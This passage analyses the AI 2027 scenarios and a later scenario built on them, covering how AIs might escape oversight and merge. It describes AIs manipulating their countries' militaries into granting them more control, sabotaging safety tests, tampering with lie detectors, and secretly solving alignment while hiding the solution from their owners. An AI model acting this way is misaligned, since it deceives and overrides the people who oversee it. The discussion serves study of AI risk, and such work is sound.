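Only the race ending of *AI 2027* contains a full value handshake. Each AI persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and each military responds by giving its AI more control. The rivalry that should have kept the systems apart gives them the control they need to make a deal. This requires both countries to have lost the ability to monitor their AIs. In the scenario, they lose it because humans rely on AIs to do most of the monitoring.

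The slowdown ending of AI 2027 gives the best argument for why an owner might stay ignorant. American diplomats warn China that its AI is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses. It then runs American-designed tests on its own computers, but its AI may have sabotaged the tests. Even a perfect lie detector might not help, because China wouldn't trust one built by an American AI, and its own AI could tamper with one built in China. China's leaders would have good reason to distrust the same offer in real life.

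*AI 2027* also suggests how the power to revoke might gradually disappear. Both countries replace their chips at the same pace, starting with the most important. If one country broke the treaty after replacing 30 percent of its chips, it would have to fight that 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as everything its rival had. This partly solves the problem of the last instalment, because each new chip helps to enforce the deal. The deterrent would be much weaker at the beginning, when a country had replaced only a few percent.

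The method requires a reliable way to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. *AI 2027* calls this impossible today but easy once someone has solved alignment. An owner who had solved it could make its AI loyal, and a loyal AI would have no reason to merge in secret. A secret merger is therefore most likely if the AI systems solve alignment before their owners do, or keep the solution from them.

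The similarity between the three endings isn't strong evidence that real AI systems would act this way, because the same group produced both scenarios. *AI 2027* compares guessing the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. The later scenario borrows Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Its author first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served many nations, but both ran into problems. The author doesn't know whether this reflects a lack of imagination or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".
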